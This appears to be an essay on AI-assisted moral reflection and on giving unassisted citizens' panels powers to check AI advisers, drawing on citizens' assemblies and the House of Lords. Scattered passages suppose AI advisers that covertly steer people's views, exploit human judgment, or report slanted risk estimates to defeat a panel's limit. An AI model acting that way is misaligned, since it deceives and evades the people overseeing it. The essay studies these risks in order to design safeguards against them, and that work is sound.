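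AI-assisted reflection helps only if AI can do philosophy well. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that people already know things nobody can verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false evidence of its age. Evolution never selected for that kind of knowledge, so the ability to gain it may come with general intelligence.

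He also judges that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but less well than PhD students. If he is right, AI is far enough ahead to make human judgment obsolete in mathematics, but not yet in philosophy. It is already that far ahead in persuasion, since it changes people's opinions more than champion debaters do. Advisers that are better at persuading people than at moral reasoning most need an outside check.

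### Doubts about certifying a better philosopher

One way to produce better AI philosophers is to have human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, even when they disagree with the conclusions. The best of those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to do.

A reader on Forethought's site replied that this isn't at all obvious. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for the Forethought podcast, also doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. Small errors could add up. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of choosing the better reasoner over one that merely sounds better, the chance that ten generations in a row choose correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A later generation might correct an earlier mistake, but it might also have inherited the standards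 that caused it.

The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that developers build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. Developers would test which AIs do best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust those AIs about ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the best way to forecast may not be the best way to do ethics. When a reader pressed him on this, he proposed also testing the AIs on philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. The reader also wanted to ask whether the AIs' basic rules of reasoning seem plausible in their own right. Both tests rely on human judgment, and if the judges had spent years learning philosophy from earlier AIs, the results would partly measure how well the new AIs agreed with the old ones. An unassisted panel of philosophers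 would be a better source of test answers.

Another reader argued that ethical knowledge comes mainly from experience of the world. If so, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster won't necessarily learn ethics that much faster. It would have to wait for people to live under a new policy and find out what was wrong with it.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests allowing a handoff only if leading AIs from several companies agree on the plan. But a reader on Forethought's site objected that a small conspiracy could manipulate all of them. Even without a conspiracy, models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

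### Whether people are safe judges

Dai is sceptical of AI philosophy, but he doesn't consider people safe judges either. He has argued that many of the ways AI can fail probably have human counterparts, and that AI designers shouldn't start by assuming people are safe. Human values developed in a narrow range of situations and may fail in new ones. He saw AI partly as an opportunity to fix this, either by helping people reflect or by transferring power to AIs built from the start to be safer than people.

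One commenter disagreed about where the danger lies, arguing that reflection can lead anywhere and that basic instincts are the safety check. Someone might conclude from a grand theory of society that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, but a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong would stop them if they listened to it.

Dai replied with a case that nobody's instincts have prepared them for, in which a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down? Does it help to save the game first, even if the player never intends to resume it? If two identical copies are running, may the player delete one? Always leaving the game on isn't a safe choice, because it might waste resources that could do far more good elsewhere. Dai later concluded that intuition and deliberate reasoning should act as checks on each other.

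An unassisted panel can readily supply the intuitive check. Its horror at a proposal to kill or enslave people is a strong reason to stop, however good the argument sounds. In the moral-advice experiments by Landes and colleagues, people followed an AI's recommendation whether or not it came with reasons, but turned against it when the reasons were absurd, so the check may still work when people partly defer to an AI. It gives much less protection against mistakes that don't feel horrifying, as deleting a saved game would not to most people, even if it were wrong.

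Dai has also described a more ambitious source of human judgment, in which an AI's goal would refer to the views that a group of simulated people eventually reached. These people would live in a familiar and supportive environment where nobody powerful could manipulate them. Simulating them would take too much computing power, so the AI would learn from real people at first and rely on them less as it became more capable. An unassisted panel has some of the same protection from manipulation, and organisers can afford one, but its members are still prone to all the ordinary human errors.

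### How much time people need

Learning which AI arguments people can safely judge might take decades, and people disagree about whether having that much time would be worthwhile. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, to work on problems such as AI persuasion, AI welfare and concentration of power. Dai replied that at least one of these problems may have no acceptable solution without a long pause in AI development. Defending people against AI persuasion, for instance, may require understanding what makes philosophical reasoning work, which could take philosophers several decades.

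MacAskill favours slowing down too, but he expects the benefits of extra time to level off quickly. He thinks going from six months to a year would achieve at least as much as going from ten years to twenty, and would be much easier to arrange. He also wants people to set AI to work on these problems early and make sure decision-makers listen to the results. Dai doubts that decision-makers could tell which results to trust, because human judgment is the only way to measure progress in philosophy, and it may be easier for AIs to exploit that judgment than to make real progress.

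Dai gave a formula to show why a long pause might still be worth a lot. Dai supposed that the chance of solving one problem after *x* years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10).

| Years of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving four such problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first for one problem, but slightly more than the first if a good future depends on solving all four. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on how many problems people really have to solve.

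The forum moderator Will Aldred later made three guesses at MacAskill's position and asked him which was right. The first was that relying on AI for moral answers could well end in catastrophe, but since a pause is unlikely, it is best to make AIs better at philosophy. The second was that aligned AIs won't corrupt human values, so people could divide up the universe's resources and trade. The third was that AIs should take over moral questions completely. Aldred agreed with Dai that a pause, combined with enhancing human intelligence, would be better than any of these.

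### If moral truth depends on us

So far, the comparison with mathematics has been based on moral realism, the view that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If moral realism is correct, an unassisted panel's conclusion is evidence about the answer, just as an amateur's observation is evidence about a star, and the judgment of a much better observer should normally outweigh it.

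Even if realism is true, an AI wouldn't necessarily be the better observer. An AI that reasons perfectly from bad starting intuitions will reach bad conclusions, and Bentham's Bulldog grants that an AI without feelings might fail to see why pain is bad. He thinks such an AI could learn human intuitions from its training data, or that developers could build conscious AIs for moral reflection if consciousness is necessary.

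On a second view, the right answer is whatever people would endorse after ideal reflection. Carlsmith sets a related standard in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He thinks philosophy is central to how people extend their concepts to new situations, and he wants AIs to be good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection. Human judgment is then part of what the AI has to get right.

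Even on this view, three weekends of discussion fall far short of ideal reflection, and an AI might predict the result of such reflection better than any panel could. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI's task would be easier, because people can test claims about what they would care about under other conditions.

An unassisted panel could provide such a test. Before the panel meets, the AI would submit a sealed prediction of its conclusion and main reasons. If the AI can't predict what ordinary people will think after three weekends, its account of what they would think after a thousand years deserves little trust. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence, since the AI could know people's present habits of thought well and still be wrong about what they would conclude with better ones.

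People may also still disagree after ideal reflection, in which case Bentham's Bulldog would have AIs act like a parliament. If half of humanity would end up as totalists, 30 percent would see no reason to create extra happy people, and 20 percent would hold a critical-level theory, each group would get a matching share of the seats. To allocate the seats fairly, the AIs would need evidence of what people would conclude through their own reflection. Views formed with the AIs' help would be poor evidence, because an AI with a slight preference for totalism could increase the totalists' share and then count the result as the will of humanity.

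Even an AI that is skilled at philosophy might not be safe to trust with human interests. Suppose people and AIs both reasoned flawlessly and concluded that each should pursue its own good and cooperate with whoever is powerful. If AIs controlled everything, they would then cooperate with one another and have no reason to look after people.

Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, is meant to cover several of these views. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow the "true, universal ethics" if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways that people endorse. If there is no such consensus, Claude should follow the ideals in the guidance, as people committed to them would refine them. The last two options make human endorsement part of the standard, so it would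 be important to know what people endorse when Claude hasn't influenced them.

On all of these views, an unassisted panel is a poor judge of whether a far more capable adviser has answered a hard moral question correctly. The panel's conclusions are more useful as data if the answer depends on people, and they are still a good way to catch an adviser that fails on easy questions.

### A warning that sounds too often

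The unaided panel works better as a warning of drift than as a check on who is right. Comparing panels with and without AI still measures how far the AI has moved people, whoever is right. But a far better adviser should often move people for good reasons, so a divergence is weaker evidence of steering. The earlier example assumed that panels diverge 60 percent of the time when the adviser steers people and 30 percent when it doesn't, so a divergence raises the probability of steering from 10 percent to about 18 percent. Suppose that with a much better adviser those rates are 65 and 55 percent. A divergence then raises the probability from 10 percent to only about 12 percent.

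Follow-up tests also get harder to interpret. If the unassisted panel rejects the AI's reasons, the reasons may be bad or the members may not have understood them.

Organisers can recover some of the warning's value by comparing advisers of equal ability. Suppose the unassisted panel finishes at 50 out of 100, a panel with one company's best model at 64, and a panel with a rival's equally capable model at 36. If these gaps are too large to be due to chance, superior reasoning can't easily explain both, since the two assisted panels moved in opposite directions. The same goes for two versions of one model that do equally well on every test of ability but lead people to different conclusions. Organisers would also have reason to worry if an adviser moved people furthest on questions that affect its maker's profits.

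The human baseline shows whether one adviser or both have changed people's views, but not which adviser is right. To judge that, organisers would need other evidence, such as a study of how each model was trained or objections from rival AIs that people can check one at a time.

### Consent without equal expertise

Of the panel's roles, giving consent depends least on its ability. A surgeon may know far better than a patient whether an operation will help, but still needs the patient's permission. Even a patient who knows nothing about surgery can refuse because she doesn't want to live with the side effects, or because nobody has explained the operation in terms she understands.

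Bentham's Bulldog doubts that human consent matters much here. He thinks democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions, and points out that nobody wants people who know nothing about cancer to vote on which treatments to develop. But choosing which treatments to develop is mostly about the means to an end that everyone shares, while deciding what the future should contain is about ends. Even in medicine, patients can refuse treatment that experts recommend.

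His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a patient refuses treatment on her own behalf, whereas a panel that refuses a plan for the distant future is deciding for animals, people not yet born and perhaps enormous numbers of digital minds. They could lose far more from a refusal than anyone alive today would gain. So human consent matters most when the consequences fall mainly on the people giving it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a deal along these lines, in which people would control the solar system and reflective AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe.

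A growing gap in ability can still undermine consent, because permission means little if an adviser can talk almost anyone into giving it. This is a reason to ask people the adviser has had no chance to persuade, even if they know less than the people it has advised. But their approval also means little unless they know enough to understand what they are accepting.

Members can consent to a plan without following all the reasoning behind it. But they should be able to explain, without notes, what the plan would change in people's lives, which parts nobody could undo, and who could stop it if it went wrong. If they can't explain this after patiently questioning human experts, they have good grounds to withhold consent, even if the plan is good.

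## What power an unassisted body should have

An unassisted panel can refuse consent to a plan, but the refusal has no effect unless someone is required to act on it. Organisers could give the panel any of five powers, from publishing a finding to vetoing a decision. No AI-free body appears to have held any of these powers, so the evidence comes from ordinary citizens' assemblies and an upper chamber of parliament.

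| Power | What triggers it | Who can override it | How people could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a finding | The panel finishes its work | Anyone in office, by ignoring it | Officials choose harmless topics or quote only the parts they like |
| Require a reasoned reply | A divergence too large to be chance | The government, by giving its reasons | Officials send fluent replies that answer nothing |
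| Delay | A repeated divergence on a decision that is hard to reverse | An elected parliament, by voting again on a fixed date | Opponents run out the clock |
| Break a tie | Equally good advisers, or two assisted panels, reach opposite answers | An elected parliament, by an ordinary vote | A company creates ties by promoting a contrary adviser |
| Veto | A large majority of the panel rejects a step that nobody could undo | The public, in a referendum | Lobbyists concentrate on the few people who can block a plan |

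### Findings and replies

Publishing a finding is the weakest power, but it can matter a lot when politicians want an answer. In Ireland, a convention of citizens and politicians recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and a later citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. The government held referendums on both proposals, and they passed with 62 percent of the vote in 2015 and 66 percent in 2018. But an assembly's support doesn't guarantee the public's. In 2024, voters rejected two amendments that followed another assembly's report.

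*Reflections from the Chair* (Ni Shuilleabhain, 2026) describes Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, whose 99 members met between May 2022 and January 2023. A parliamentary committee supported all the assembly's recommendations, and in 2024 the government supported all but 10. But the government had chosen the topic, and in Ireland the prime minister nominates the chair. A government with that much control over an unassisted panel could avoid an awkward finding by not giving the panel the question.

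A leader's promise to act on a deliberative body's findings adds little to their force, as the French case shows. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of the Citizens' Convention for Climate, a group of 150 people chosen by lot, with "no filter", though he kept three "wild cards" for rejecting proposals. According to *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), the members approved 149 measures and he committed to following up 146. Carbone 4's *Climate law analysis* later counted 18 that survived unchanged, 26 that disappeared and the rest that survived in part. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20 percent of the recommendations and another 51 percent in a modified form. That is a substantial effect, but the government chose which proposals to weaken. It preferred incentives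 to regulation and did more with detailed proposals.

East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 77,000 people, has a stronger rule for how politicians respond to citizens' recommendations. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent council of 24 citizens, which calls citizens' assemblies and follows up their recommendations. Niessen and Reuchamps (2022), in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*, explain that politicians must justify every rejection and meet the assembly's members at three public sessions, the third a year after the second. The law does not require politicians to accept the recommendations, because the Belgian constitution leaves members of parliament free to decide for themselves.

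The system has produced results, but they are hard to count. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) credits it with a total ban on smartphones in schools, which took effect in 2025 after one group of citizens had proposed a partial ban and another a total one. Bürgerrat's *45 ideas on the future of housing* reports that the government carried out 20 recommendations from a housing assembly, but Mehr Demokratie's version of the same article notes that there is no official breakdown. *The Ostbelgien Model* by Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) adds that parliament often found early recommendations too vague to turn into law, or already had similar policies. Members now explain the purpose of each recommendation so that lawmakers can use the idea even if they can't use the wording.

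The power to require a reply from the government suits an unassisted panel well. Most differences between its conclusions and an assisted panel's probably have innocent causes, and asking for an explanation takes little effort even when nothing is wrong. The government would have to explain what led the assisted panel to its conclusion, in terms that unassisted members could question. Since an AI could quickly write many polished replies, a minister should also have to defend the reply in person, as in East Belgium.

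### How the House of Lords delays a law

Britain's unelected upper chamber, the House of Lords, can delay most bills for about a year. After that, the elected House of Commons can pass the same bill again without the Lords' agreement.

A delay can lead to a different decision, as a recent bill on assisted dying shows. In 2025 the Commons voted by a margin of 23 to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales end their lives. In the Lords, a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments and the bill ran out of time (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). In September 2026 the Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 to 270 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*).

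Opponents of the bill can say that the delay gave the Commons time to think again, while supporters can say that unelected peers killed a law that elected politicians had already approved. The votes don't show which side is right, because a lot else changed between them, including the prime minister. But the case shows how a delay can become a veto in practice. This was a private member's bill, which gets much less debating time than a government bill, so opponents could block it just by prolonging the debate.

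An unassisted panel's power of delay should therefore end on a fixed date, with an automatic vote in parliament that nobody can block by prolonging debate. During the delay, the organisers should hold a second pair of panels and test whether the AI's reasons persuade people who never used it, so that parliament has new evidence when it votes again.

### Breaking ties between advisers

An unassisted panel is a poor judge of a single adviser that far outperforms it, but it can still help when two such advisers disagree. Suppose each adviser correctly answers 95 percent of questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 9.5 percent of questions, and each is then equally likely to be right. Letting a panel decide these questions would raise the chance of a correct decision on them from 50 to 60 percent, if the panel is right 60 percent of the time and its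 errors are unrelated to the advisers'.

The questions that divide good advisers are probably hard for people too. If the panel is right less than half the time on those questions, tossing a coin would be more accurate. It might still be better to let the panel decide when the question is about what people want, since its answer would carry at least some consent.

The main danger is that someone creates a tie on purpose. A company that expected the panel to favour its position could do this by promoting an adviser that contradicted the others. Organisers should choose the eligible advisers before anyone knows the question, and check that the advisers perform about equally well.

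### When a veto pays

A veto would let an unassisted panel stop a plan that the assisted side supports. Let *p* be the chance that the assisted conclusion is bad, *h* the share of bad conclusions that the panel blocks, and *L* the loss avoided each time. Let *f* be the share of good conclusions that it blocks, and *C* the cost of blocking one. The veto pays if

*p* · *h* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *C*

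Suppose *p* is 0.05, *h* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and *f* is 0.3. Out of 1,000 conclusions, 50 are bad, and the panel blocks 25 of them. It also blocks 285 of the 950 good ones, or more than eleven good conclusions for every bad one. The veto therefore does more good than harm only if blocking a good conclusion does less than about 8.8 units of harm, roughly an eleventh of the harm a bad one does.

| Case | *p* | *h* | *f* | *L* | Veto pays if *C* is below |
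|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 8.8 |
| Much better adviser | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Two panels must both object | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 100 | 14.6 |
| Policy that people can soon repeal | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Lock-in | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 88 |

A better adviser weakens the case for a veto because fewer of its conclusions are bad. The true limit might be lower than 1.7, since people may also reject more good conclusions when they can't follow the reasoning.

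Requiring two panels to object helps because it removes more false alarms than true ones. The figures in that row assume that the panels' mistakes are independent. Two panels from the same public will share some prejudices, but they are unlikely to share problems such as a domineering chair.

All these inputs are guesses, and *p* is the hardest to estimate. The formula can still show what two people disagree about. One may think the adviser is unreliable, while the other thinks blocking a good plan would be disastrous.

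### Why delay is cheaper, and when a veto is worth its price

*C* is smaller for a delay than for a permanent veto. Suppose a good plan would bring benefits worth 2 a year for the next 20 years. A permanent veto would lose all 40, far above the limit of 8.8, while a one-year delay would lose 2.

Delay also stops fewer bad plans, because their supporters can wait. If it stops half as many as a veto would, it prevents an average loss of 1.25 per conclusion (0.05 × 0.25 × 100) and causes an average loss of 0.57 (0.95 × 0.3 × 2). The veto prevents a loss of 2.5 and causes one of 11.4, so in this example only delay is worth having.

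That result depends on good plans coming back after the delay. If more than about 6 percent of them never came back, the delay would do more harm than good. This risk is the strongest reason for the automatic vote.

The case for a veto is strongest just before lock-in. *L* is then very large, because nobody could correct a mistake later. *C* can be fairly small, because a later panel could approve the same plan. If humanity wanted to permanently fix who owns other star systems, waiting ten years would probably do little harm compared with getting it wrong. After lock-in, a veto is useless because it can no longer prevent any loss.

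The House of Lords has powers that fit this pattern. It can only delay an ordinary bill, but it keeps a full veto over any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years. A House of Commons that could postpone elections could avoid being voted out.

Blocking a plan can also cause lock-in. A species may die out while a panel waits for more evidence, or a rival country may take an irreversible step first. Before using a veto, the panel should have to consider what would become impossible if it did nothing.

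An automatic trigger would stop a government from avoiding the panel by calling a momentous step routine. *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy*, the OECD's overview, describes laws that require citizen deliberation before the law on a particular issue can change. A similar law could list the irreversible steps that need an unassisted panel's approval, and require the panel's consent to shorten the list.

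### A few people against the public

Delays and vetoes favour the status quo, since a panel can use them to stop a reform but not to start one. If a society treats animals or digital minds badly, a veto on reform could prolong the harm. One remedy is to let each veto expire after, say, five years unless a newly drawn panel renews it. Another is to let panels demand a fresh vote on existing policies.

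A veto also lets a very small group overrule millions of people. Suppose 45 percent of the public would oppose a plan after deliberating on it. A random panel of 120 would still contain a majority against it about 12 percent of the time, by chance. If a veto required two thirds of the panel, chance would almost never produce one. East Belgium asks its assemblies to seek consensus and, if they can't reach it, requires a four-fifths majority for a recommendation. But a four-fifths threshold for a veto would let just over a fifth of the panel prevent one.

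The public needs a way to override the panel, and British Columbia's experience shows that the details of the override can decide the outcome. The province's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform worked for almost 10 months, held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions before it recommended a new voting system. In a 2005 referendum, 57.7 percent of voters agreed, but the government had required 60 percent, so the old system stayed. Policy Options' *BC electoral reform* (2005) reports that the government decided to ask voters again. In the second referendum, in 2009, support was only 39 percent.

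In British Columbia's first referendum, 58 percent of voters supported the assembly's proposal, but it failed because it needed 60 percent. If overriding a panel's veto also took 60 percent, a panel of 120 people could block something a clear majority of the public wanted. Requiring a simple majority seems fairer. For an irreversible step, it might be wise to require two such majorities at least a year apart, since support in British Columbia fell by almost 19 points between the two referendums.

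### How power changes a panel

A panel may stop being neutral once it has power. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) contrasts the French climate convention, which it describes as a political chamber, with Britain's climate assembly, which existed to inform one. Macron's promise gave the convention political power from the start. Public-law experts helped make its proposals legally robust, its organisers supported members in acting as spokespeople, and the national press paid attention.

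*Deliberating on climate action* also reports sustained contact between the members and the steering board, and an emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent. None of this proves that anyone captured the convention, and legal help probably made its proposals more useful. But pressure to agree in an unassisted panel would hide the range of opinion that organisers want to compare with the assisted panel's.

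Giving the unassisted panel power could also distort the comparison. If only that panel could block a plan, its members might take the task more seriously than the assisted members. Any difference between the panels' conclusions would then reflect that power as well as the other panel's use of AI. Organisers could avoid this by giving the panels in the comparison no power beyond publishing their results. If the panels diverged repeatedly on a serious question, a newly drawn body, also without AI, would decide whether to delay or veto the plan.

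Someone who wanted to control that body might find it easier to influence who is chosen for it than to persuade its members. In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) warn that organisers often present selection as a neutral technical step, although it involves political choices about which groups to represent. They cite the Global Assembly, where an algorithm excluded participants from Pacific Island states on grounds of fairness, even though climate change affects those states more than most. The selection rules for a body with a veto should therefore be public, and no company whose adviser is in question should supply the selection software.

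Politicians can also control a citizens' body through its agenda. In East Belgium the citizens' council chooses the topics, but a rule change now requires at least one to come from the parliament's leadership. Velghe and colleagues see benefits in this, because politicians can get advice on matters they are about to decide, but think the parliament's influence needs watching.

### Values, acceptable risk and technical diagnosis

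An unassisted body's powers should also be limited by subject. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Emergencies also have to be left to officials, but an assembly could set limits on their response in advance.

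An unassisted panel could divide the work with experts in the same way. For example, it could ban deployment of any system of a certain kind whose chance of causing irreversible harm is above 1 in 100,000 a year. Experts would estimate the chance for each system, and the veto would apply automatically if the estimate was too high, so the panel would never have to judge the engineering.

This arrangement depends heavily on the estimate. If the experts got it from an AI, a slanted AI could defeat the panel's limit by reporting a low figure. The panel should therefore be able to demand a reasoned explanation of where the number came from and a second estimate from people who did not use that AI. It should not be able to substitute its own number.

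Many questions combine technical and value judgments. The British assisted dying bill covered people expected to die within six months. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of parliament, told the Commons that he was wrong about such predictions as often as he was right. Evaluating the bill therefore requires a technical judgment about how accurate doctors are and a value judgment about how many mistaken predictions a society should tolerate.

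Technical models can also contain value judgments. If an economist discounts the future at 3 percent a year, a harm in 200 years counts about 1/370 as much as the same harm today. A government could call the discount rate a technical detail and keep it from the panel, although it largely determines how much weight the analysis gives to future people. The panel should be able to claim such questions, and a court or another independent body should settle disputes.

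### Whether the losers accept the decision

Some people won't get their way, whoever holds these powers. Political scientists call their willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on losers' consent in which 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Everyone then learned that each decision had gone against them.

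An AI had earlier held a 45-minute spoken interview with about half the participants about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display of other people's positions and could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences. Among participants who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group reached it by 0.77. It raised willingness to comply by 0.34, which could have been chance (p = 0.06), and had no measurable effect on support for the policies.

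So people can trust a decision more without liking it better. This is encouraging for a panel that has to disappoint many people. But the effect on trust was much smaller, at about 0.18 standard deviations, among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so took losing harder. People who had spent months campaigning for a plan might react the same way to a panel's veto.

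The researchers also arranged the majority that the display showed. To make everyone lose, they chose which profiles each person saw so that the crowd always seemed to disagree with that person. This was a sensible way to study losing, but it means that a display can increase trust in a result even when the majority it shows is misleading. An unassisted body should therefore let outsiders check its votes. It should also have people choose the recordings, because in the experiment an AI selected the excerpts and estimated where each speaker stood.

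In follow-up interviews, participants wanted to know why a proposal had passed or failed, and one complained that majority support was "not a reason". Several wanted a chance to revise the proposal or vote again. A panel that blocks a plan could meet both requests by publishing its reasons, including the minority's, and naming the changes or evidence that would lead it to reconsider.

An unassisted panel might also make AI-assisted decisions easier to accept. Some people expect less of a deliberation when AI helps to run it, and they might be more willing to accept the result if people without AI had reviewed it and found no reason to object. Researchers could test this by telling some people on the losing side about the panel's review, telling others only the decision, and comparing the two groups' reactions.
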